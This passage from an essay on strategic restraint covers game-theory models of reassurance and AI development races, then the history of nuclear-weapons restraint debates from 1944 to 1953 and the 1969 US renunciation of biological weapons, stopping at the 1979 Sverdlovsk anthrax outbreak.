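When *t* is one third, both conditions hold for any *α* between 2/3 and 2. Within that range, each player's first move reveals its type. Hostile players also cooperate if less is at stake, waiting until the more important meeting to defect, and nobody risks cooperating if more is at stake.

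Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The mathematics supports this, but the range of suitable values for *α* becomes very narrow when trust is low. If *t* is 10 per cent, *α* has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Two governments would struggle to find a step within that range, especially as neither knows exactly how suspicious the other is.

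In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. Each player saw on a computer their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one in three, one in two, or two in three. The first round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to twice as much.

The players responded to the stakes much as Kydd's model predicts. At the lowest stakes, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of good intentions. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stakes were in the middle of the range.

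But they cooperated far less often than the model predicts. Even at the best stakes, just over 40 per cent of peaceful pairs cooperated at the second meeting. When the odds of a peaceful partner were two in three, the highest rate was 54 per cent. When the odds were one in three, peaceful pairs cooperated only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes.

Much of this was needless pessimism. With the better odds and *α* at 0.6, a peaceful player who cooperated at the first meeting could expect to earn 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for one who refused. Yoder and Haynes found that, among peaceful players who stood to earn more by cooperating, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Experienced officials might do better than students, but they would also face a harder problem because they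 aren't given the odds that a rival is peaceful.

A real state also tends to give up more when it signals restraint than a player in Kydd's model does. As Yoder points out, a state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes more exposed to all the others. A state gives up less to make a threat believable. Its leader can issue the threat in public, knowing that voters will punish a retreat, and loses nothing by this if he or she means to stand firm. Voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint to a rival they dislike. Yoder bases this comparison largely on the kinds of signal that scholars have proposed, and leaves open how often states use each kind.

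Peaceful states may also see no need to make sacrifices to signal their intentions. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not tell whether the United States shared its preference for open trade. The United States kept its tariffs high, but even a country that favoured open trade might have done that, as long as Britain kept its own market open to everyone.

### Tit-for-tat

Reassurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the players expect to meet again, each can make its future restraint depend on what the other does now. The simplest way is tit-for-tat, in which a player holds back on the first move and then copies the other's last move. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It won both, the second against more than sixty entries.

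Tit-for-tat works when the future matters enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint gives each player 4, racing alone gives the racer 5, and a mutual race gives each player 2. Against tit-for-tat, a player who starts to race gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, because the other side races too. If the chance of another round is always one in three, the player can expect half a later round on average, so the gain and the loss are equal. If the chance is higher, restraint is better.

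Delay makes this much harder. If the other side takes five rounds to notice, the cheat collects its extra 1 five times. The chance of another round then has to be at least 80 per cent for restraint to be worthwhile. In the race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a new capability only when its owner deploys it. The model includes this delay because AI companies often have more capable systems in-house than the ones they have released.

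Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one side wrongly believes that the other has raced, it races in reply, the other does the same, and the two can keep retaliating in turn. Letting an occasional offence pass can end the cycle, but a greedy rival may learn how many offences it can get away with. And tit-for-tat cannot deter a rival that expects to win everything in the current round, because a race for a technology that would let its owner dominate everyone else may have no next round in which to retaliate.

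### Osgood's small steps and the summer of 1963

Two governments that are already racing and follow tit-for-tat will keep racing, because each copies the other. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

Under Osgood's plan, one side announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other to respond in kind, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the other has agreed to anything. The other side should be able to check that the step was taken. If it responds, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the first side takes a few more small steps before giving up, unlike a player of tit-for-tat. If the other side tries to take advantage, the first side resists firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position. Osgood wanted the United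 States to keep its nuclear forces throughout, so that a rebuff could never leave it helpless. In terms of the stag hunt, those forces were a hedge that reduced how much trust the United States needed in order to cooperate.

President Kennedy seemed to try something similar the following year. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he called for a change in American attitudes to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said the Soviet Union would stop making strategic bombers. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications line. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in the autumn Kennedy approved sales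 of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), saw the episode as a partial test of ideas like Osgood's and thought it had gone well until the steps dwindled late in the year.

The order of events fits Osgood's plan, but the speech may not have caused all that followed. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the Soviet Union had agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow, so Khrushchev had agreed to them before hearing of the American halt. The two countries had been negotiating about tests on and off since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West.

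The early steps also required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and bombers mattered less to the Soviet Union as it turned to missiles. By Kydd's reasoning, a hostile government could have taken either step, so neither should have been very convincing. The treaty required more sacrifice, but both countries went on testing underground and building missiles. The episode is reasonable evidence that small steps can improve the mood between two rivals and help them finish an agreement that both already want, but weak evidence that such steps can win over a government that prefers to race.

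### Races in which carelessness helps

So far each side has had only two options, to race or to hold back. A developer that races also has to choose how careful to be, and its choice depends partly on what it knows about its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice for teams trying to create the first powerful AI.

Each team in the model has an ability set at random between zero and an upper limit. It then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, so going from full precautions to none adds 1, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its system works and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a team's own success is worth 1. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's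 "enmity", so at the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how careful the teams would be under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for four sample races.

| Race | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own ability | Every team knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
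| Two teams, abilities up to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, abilities up to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, abilities up to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, abilities up to 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know even their own ability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference. A team that learns it is weak knows it has little chance of winning safely, so when teams know only their own abilities, most of the danger comes from races in which all of them happen to be weak. When they know everyone's abilities, the danger comes from close races, where the leader has to cut precautions to keep the second team from overtaking it.

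Teams learning about one another can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the second row, making all abilities public lowers the danger from 56 per cent to 42 per cent. In the third row, it raises the danger from 33 per cent to 42 per cent, because abilities vary more and two weak teams seldom race each other. Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three columns. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own ability and abilities vary widely, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.

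Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, knowing what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That poorly describes companies that have since released powerful systems and can compare them. Those companies are somewhere between the second and third columns, since each can study its rivals' released models but not their unreleased ones.

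### When knowing more about a rival helps

The most doubtful assumption in that model is that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a similar race between two states in which luck can also affect who wins. How much luck matters depends on decisiveness, their term for how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory.

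In most versions of their model, races are more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, because each state then has a strong reason to cut a few more corners. If the outcome is largely luck, cutting corners gains little and both states can be careful.

Luck also affects whether it is safer for two states to know each other's abilities. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but abandon safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. In the example they plotted, public knowledge of abilities was safer until decisiveness passed 6, and more dangerous above that. At 6, a state whose lead equals a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all precautions has about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

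They illustrated this with Cold War cases. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave the American programme low priority. Sputnik then revealed a close race, and the United States hurried to revive a delayed project. In the missile gap of the late 1950s, by contrast, the United States built quickly because it had too little information. On decisiveness, they point out that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American government was spending heavily.

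These examples illustrate the model more than they test it. The United States entered the Second World War between 1940 and 1942, which would have made the government readier to spend whatever physicists thought about uranium. Building more missiles is also not quite the same as building them carelessly, and a failed satellite launch endangered nobody in the Soviet Union.

A close race is not always the most dangerous kind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which the two sides' progress changes over time. In that model, a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one if the rivals are bitter enemies, but safer if there is less enmity between them. If that is right, a leader who pulls further ahead of a bitter enemy may make the race more dangerous.

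Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance because both sides run risky tests. Each state then takes even less care, since its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger.

Most of these models leave out things that a real government would have to consider. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can choose to be careful but can't drop out, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow each state to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest between two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. It acknowledges that smaller states and private companies may be racing too, and that real developers can choose how much to spend on safety. Armstrong's model and Emery-Xu's both assume that losing is never worse than a disaster, which excludes any group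 that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Enmity is also fixed in the models, although in practice it may depend on how much the two sides know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend secrecy about capabilities in some races, but they acknowledge that it can make trust harder to build. A government that hides its progress to avoid a close race also makes its restraint harder for others to see. If it wants a rival to respond to that restraint, it will have to reveal enough for the rival to verify it, and accept that the rival may learn how close the race is.

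## What happened when nuclear scientists argued for restraint?

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had to guess what Germany, and then the Soviet Union, was doing. Several of them argued for restraint between 1944 and 1950, and the American government usually decided against them. Historians have since read many of the German and Soviet records and can now check some of the guesses on both sides.

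### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project to deter a German bomb, a strategy Frisch and Peierls had proposed in 1940. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes an essay in which Rotblat says he never imagined the Allies using their own bomb, even on Germany.

In March 1944, at the Los Alamos laboratory, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remark after dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls feeling this as the betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. But he stayed. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says that the Germans were unlikely to finish first if the work was taking the Americans so long, but that they might still find a short cut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned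 its project long before, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Hardly anyone followed Joseph Rotblat in leaving Los Alamos. Some colleagues told him they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others said it would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide how the bomb would be used. Security officers at Los Alamos also forbade him to discuss his reasons, so his example had little chance to spread. They had compiled a thick and largely invented dossier accusing him of spying, and the official explanation for his departure was worry about his wife in Poland.

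The danger of a German bomb had faded earlier than scientists at Los Alamos knew. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb. They seem to have made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not believe what they did hear. By the time the news was certain, the project's leaders had other uses in mind for the weapon. People who build a weapon as a hedge against one enemy may find, as Rotblat did, that those in charge want to keep it for use against another enemy.

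### Bohr's case for telling Moscow

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who talked with Rotblat at Los Alamos about a coming arms race, wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reprints much of the memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944. He argued that any advantage from the bomb would be temporary, and that it would permanently endanger everyone unless countries agreed on how to control it. To prevent a secret race, they would have to be open about their industry and military preparations, which he thought no government would accept without some guarantee of its own safety.

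Bohr thought the timing was crucial. In 1944 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies. They could begin by asking one another what each would do if physics made an atomic bomb possible, which would reveal little because the outlines of the physics were public. The concessions each offered would help the others judge its sincerity. If the United States waited until rival programmes were well advanced, the same approach would look like coercion, and no great country would give in to it.

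Roosevelt gave Bohr a long interview that August. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the idea of telling the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

The Soviet Union had good sources on the Allied bomb project. The LessWrong post *Notes on Dark Sun*, which collects passages from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes the Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war. He found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them secret American ones. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have done the Allies very little harm, and it might have done some good, since Stalin knew that they were hiding it from him. But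 Bohr's plan also required Stalin to open Soviet factories to foreigners, and he seems much less likely to have agreed to that.

### Whether to use the bomb on Japan

Officials in Washington already knew that other countries would eventually build the bomb, and the dispute was over what to do before then. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, warned Harry Truman in April, less than two weeks after Roosevelt's death, that the United States would almost certainly lose its monopoly.

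In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that neither secrecy nor a larger stockpile would keep American cities safe. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, so it was likely to find uranium. A rival who expected to be outgunned might be more tempted to strike first. They thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, just over four years after the first American one.

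Franck and his colleagues made separate appeals to readers who believed in an international agreement and to those who thought an arms race was inevitable. They told the first group that the United States should avoid a surprise attack on a Japanese city, because few governments would afterwards trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. It should instead show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the member countries and the American public approved, the United States could then use it on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum. They told the second group that the United States should hide the bomb for as long as possible. Other countries would be slower to start building their own if they were unsure that it worked, and in five or six years the United States could build a large stockpile.

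The second appeal underestimated what Soviet spies had found out, but it may still have been partly right. Stalin launched his crash programme only in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Proof that the bomb worked therefore seems to have mattered to him, but a demonstration on an island would have given him the same proof.

Five days after the Franck Report, a panel of four leading physicists gave the government different advice. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, reported that some scientists wanted a demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others wanted to save American lives and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one kind of bomb. The panel leaned towards the second group, and could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Like Franck, panel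 member Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, was thinking about future restraint, but he favoured using the bomb because he felt that people would not grasp the need to avoid a nuclear war until they had seen the bomb used.

The panel did accept part of Bohr's case. It recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking them how the discovery might improve relations. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

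Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, tried again on 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 co-signers wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They thought the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint", and that a country that ignored this obligation would find it harder to bring the weapon under control.

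Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the *Szilard Petition* before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to it. In *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) finds no sign that anyone with the authority to drop the bomb agonized over it beforehand. We therefore can't test whether American restraint in 1945 would have made Stalin more trusting, but the 1946 negotiations give some idea of what he wanted.

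### Two plans for international control

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, headed the committee they reported to, so their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

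In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Much of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for a power plant, so a government could do most of it legally and then decide to build one. Inspectors would have to know as much about a plant as the people who ran it. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors to question staff and check instruments, and able scientists would not want such dreary work. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

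Their alternative was to take the dangerous work away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium supplies and run the plants that could make bomb material, while governments and companies could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. Inspection would then be much simpler, because any national plant for making bomb material would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would be alarmed and would have plants on their own territory with which to respond.

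The Authority would begin by surveying and controlling uranium, move on to production, and study explosives last. The United States would hand over information as each stage required it. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival as much as one year of a five-year effort. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and the consultants observed that the country would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed partway.

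Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the report but added penalties. OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history, says the consultants deliberately did not mention enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it.

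Baruch wanted to remove the veto because there would be little time to argue. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. His concern about time was fair, but removing the veto would not have solved the problem, because forcing the Soviet Union or the United States to accept a serious punishment could still have meant war. Time's *Faces to the Sun*, a report on the speech, said that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

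Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, telegraphed the wording to Washington.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet position in 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
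| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be settled later | Once controls and penalties are working | At the start |
| Inspection | Narrow, since only the authority may do dangerous work | Much the same | Little at first; from November, inspectors under the Security Council |
| Punishment of violators | Left open | Fixed in advance, with no veto | Subject to the veto |

### Why the Soviet Union refused

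*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the Soviet side using Stalin's papers. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, denounced the plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed all inspection. In November Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved. Holloway doesn't take this as evidence that either man expected or wanted an agreement. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and until he had one, he wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly.

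The order of steps gave Stalin another reason to refuse. The Authority would first survey uranium, which meant letting foreigners into Soviet territory to locate the mines. The United States would give up its bombs only after others had agreed that the controls were adequate. If the plan broke down halfway, the Soviet Union would have exposed its programme and the United States would still have its weapons. The consultants had designed this arrangement to reassure Americans, which is also why it didn't reassure Stalin. Gromyko proposed the reverse order, which would have required the Americans to disarm before they had any means of checking on the Soviet Union.

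Ten members of the United Nations commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the plan had effectively failed.

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. These two claims explain Stalin's refusal differently. An earlier and more generous offer might have worked if Stalin was only responding to what he expected of Truman, but not if he wanted the bomb whatever Truman did. The remark is second-hand, from a biography by Gromyko's son, but it fits the date of the crash programme and suggests that dropping Baruch's veto clause would not have been enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise thinks that Stalin would not have accepted any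 plan that limited Soviet sovereignty when he was so close to a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

In 1945 most American atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb. Many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, so the Soviet test of August 1949 came as a shock. It followed the Berlin blockade and came as the communists were winning in China. One proposed response was a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei and produce a much larger explosion.

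Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been promoting the Super for years. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York lists others who now campaigned for it, including the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Senator Brien McMahon, and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. They argued that the Soviet Union was bound to build one sooner or later, and that if America held back, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst surrendering. They saw no moral difference between developing the Super and developing any other weapon.

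The Commission asked for the opinion of its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. The committee met on 29 and 30 October and opposed an all-out effort, which none of the eight members present supported. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons, and in the same report they recommended more work on battlefield bombs and looked favourably on expanding the production of bomb material. They also supported research on "boosting" ordinary atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. But there was no limit to how powerful it could be, a single one might devastate hundreds of square miles, and it would be of little use except for killing civilians.

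The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted to renounce the Super unconditionally. In response to the argument about Soviet progress, they said that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped to set "by example some limitations on the totality of war". In effect, they proposed unilateral restraint, with the existing atomic bombs as a hedge.

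Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They believed the United States could probably detect a violation without inspectors. According to the committee, nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and American monitors had just detected the Soviet atomic test from a great distance. A government that broke the pledge would therefore probably be caught before it had a weapon it could rely on.

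Several of the advisers had changed their minds before. Fermi endorsed work on the Super during the war, opposed it late in 1945, and urged it again from early 1947 until that October. Oppenheimer and Conant had also supported research on it in the two years before the meeting. Their opponents could reasonably ask what had changed besides the Soviet Union getting the bomb.

Lilienthal, by then the Commission's chairman, and most of the other commissioners agreed with the committee. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners acknowledged that the question was too large for them to settle. Truman made the decision on 31 January 1950. According to the New York Review of Books, he announced only that he had told the Commission to continue its work, but the newspapers reported that he had ordered the bomb. In March he secretly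 ordered an all-out effort.

He was right that the Soviet Union would not wait. In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, Soviet officials assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several students to study a hydrogen bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. One of the students was Andrei Sakharov, later a famous dissident. In the institute's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he remembers an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable".

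### Would waiting have cost much?

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, re-examined the decision in 1975. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have carried on despite American restraint. In his scenario, the United States would meanwhile have kept improving its ordinary atomic bombs and started a crash programme of its own after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a large bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion.

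| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between late 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between late 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

The Soviet bomb comes later in the most probable alternative because York thought the American test of 1952, code-named Mike, had helped the Soviet programme. The test showed that a much bigger explosion was possible, and its fallout may have contained clues to the design. Even in the worst case, the two countries would have drawn level. Going from a first test to a useful number of weapons takes years, and Wellerstein puts the 1955 totals at 3,057 American nuclear weapons and 200 Soviet ones. The United States had also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, slightly more powerful than the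 Soviet device of 1953.

York thought that if nobody had found the design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, the two leaders might have been able to agree not to build the weapon. He put the odds at much less than even but thought the chance worth a small risk.

Some of this is guesswork. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial design in 1951 while working in the crash programme, and Wellerstein wonders whether they would have found it without one. If not, a later American effort might have taken longer than York allowed. It is also unclear how much the Mike test helped the Soviet Union. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) contends that American tests gave other countries essential information, and notes that Oppenheimer had wanted to delay Mike partly for fear of what its fallout would reveal. But Soviet scientists later said they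 had bungled their analysis of the fallout. The test did spur them on. A month later, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, ordered its leading physicists to make every effort to finish their own device.

Sakharov thought the Soviet Union would have gone ahead with its programme even if the United States had held back. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have tried to profit from it in either case. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and did not know what Stalin was thinking, but he knew the programme from the inside, and his judgement agrees with the records of how early it began.

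Sakharov's judgement is compatible with York's. York's two alternatives assume that Stalin would have gone ahead, and York claims that the United States could have tolerated this. Sakharov's remark counts more against the hope of leading by example. By Kydd's reasoning, American restraint would have been a weak signal anyway, since the United States had a growing stock of atomic bombs and would have sacrificed little by giving up the Super. The Fermi and Rabi proposal is less vulnerable to this objection because it relied on detecting tests rather than on winning Stalin's trust. If Stalin had signed and then cheated, the United States would probably have found out while its atomic arsenal was still intact.

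### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 it was too late to keep atomic energy secret, and President Eisenhower tried sharing it. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that December, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Advance's *On This Day* calls the proposal noble but also "an acknowledgement of reality". The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the United States and other countries began helping governments around the world build research reactors.

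Lilienthal's consultants had also wanted to promote peaceful uses, but with an international body owning the dangerous plants. Under Atoms for Peace, governments owned the reactors and promised not to misuse them. Barnard and colleagues had warned in 1946 that such promises would strain nations' good faith too much, even if inspectors checked them.

India's programme confirmed the warning. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspection. Uranium fuel produces plutonium as it burns in a reactor, and Indian engineers built a plant to extract it, using chemistry that the United States had made public. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. The government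 called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. The United States and the Soviet Union had also experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining, so the claim had some basis, but Canada rejected it and cut off nuclear cooperation.

Indian leaders may not have been planning a bomb when they accepted the reactor. India then lost a border war to China, and China tested a bomb. India also had capable physicists who might eventually have built a suitable reactor without help, so foreign aid probably affected when India got the bomb more than whether it did. Baruch had worried that a government would seize an international plant and have a bomb within a year, but India already owned its reactor and did not need to seize one.

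## When a state gives up a weapon, do rivals follow or take advantage?

Oppenheimer's committee hoped in 1949 that the United States could set an example by not developing the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead with the bomb, so nobody found out whether the example would have worked. On 25 November 1969, however, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare, get rid of its biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

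### Why Nixon ended the programme

The decision followed a review of more than six months, the first in over 15 years. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can harm people the attacker did not target, so many officials doubted that they had much military value. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon reportedly told the speechwriter William Safire that it would. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who put the case to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that American work would show other countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which the United States, with its large nuclear arsenal, had good reason to prevent.

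Nixon stopped the US biological weapons programme just as it was succeeding after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, so the weapons were not simply useless. But they could work and still add little to a nuclear arsenal, and the better they worked, the more the United States stood to lose if poorer countries copied them.

Nixon kept other weapons, including lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, which he promised not to use first. In the announcement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said he hoped to set an example. He also assured Americans that they would not be "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints", because the intelligence agencies would keep a careful watch on other countries' programmes.

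### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had also abandoned its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed separating them at first, but changed its mind in 1971 and negotiated the final wording with the United States. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Milton Leitenberg (2014) writes that the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Accounts differ on how much verification the British draft would have allowed.

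Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had rejected such a veto for atomic energy in 1946, but the American government accepted it for biological weapons, having already decided to give them up whatever other countries did.

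### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in the enlarged programme, plus a large military testing ground. The defence, agriculture and health ministries ran some of the sites. Others belonged to Biopreparat, a new organisation that passed for a civilian biotechnology enterprise but reported to the military. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin mass production if the government expected a major war.

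The Soviet biological weapons programme was even more secret than the nuclear one, because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that very few officials had the clearance to know about it. Western intelligence agencies had not kept the careful watch that Nixon promised. When a senior insider described the programme to Western governments in 1989, it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

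### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

They got one strong hint in April and May 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected an accident at a military microbiology facility in the city.

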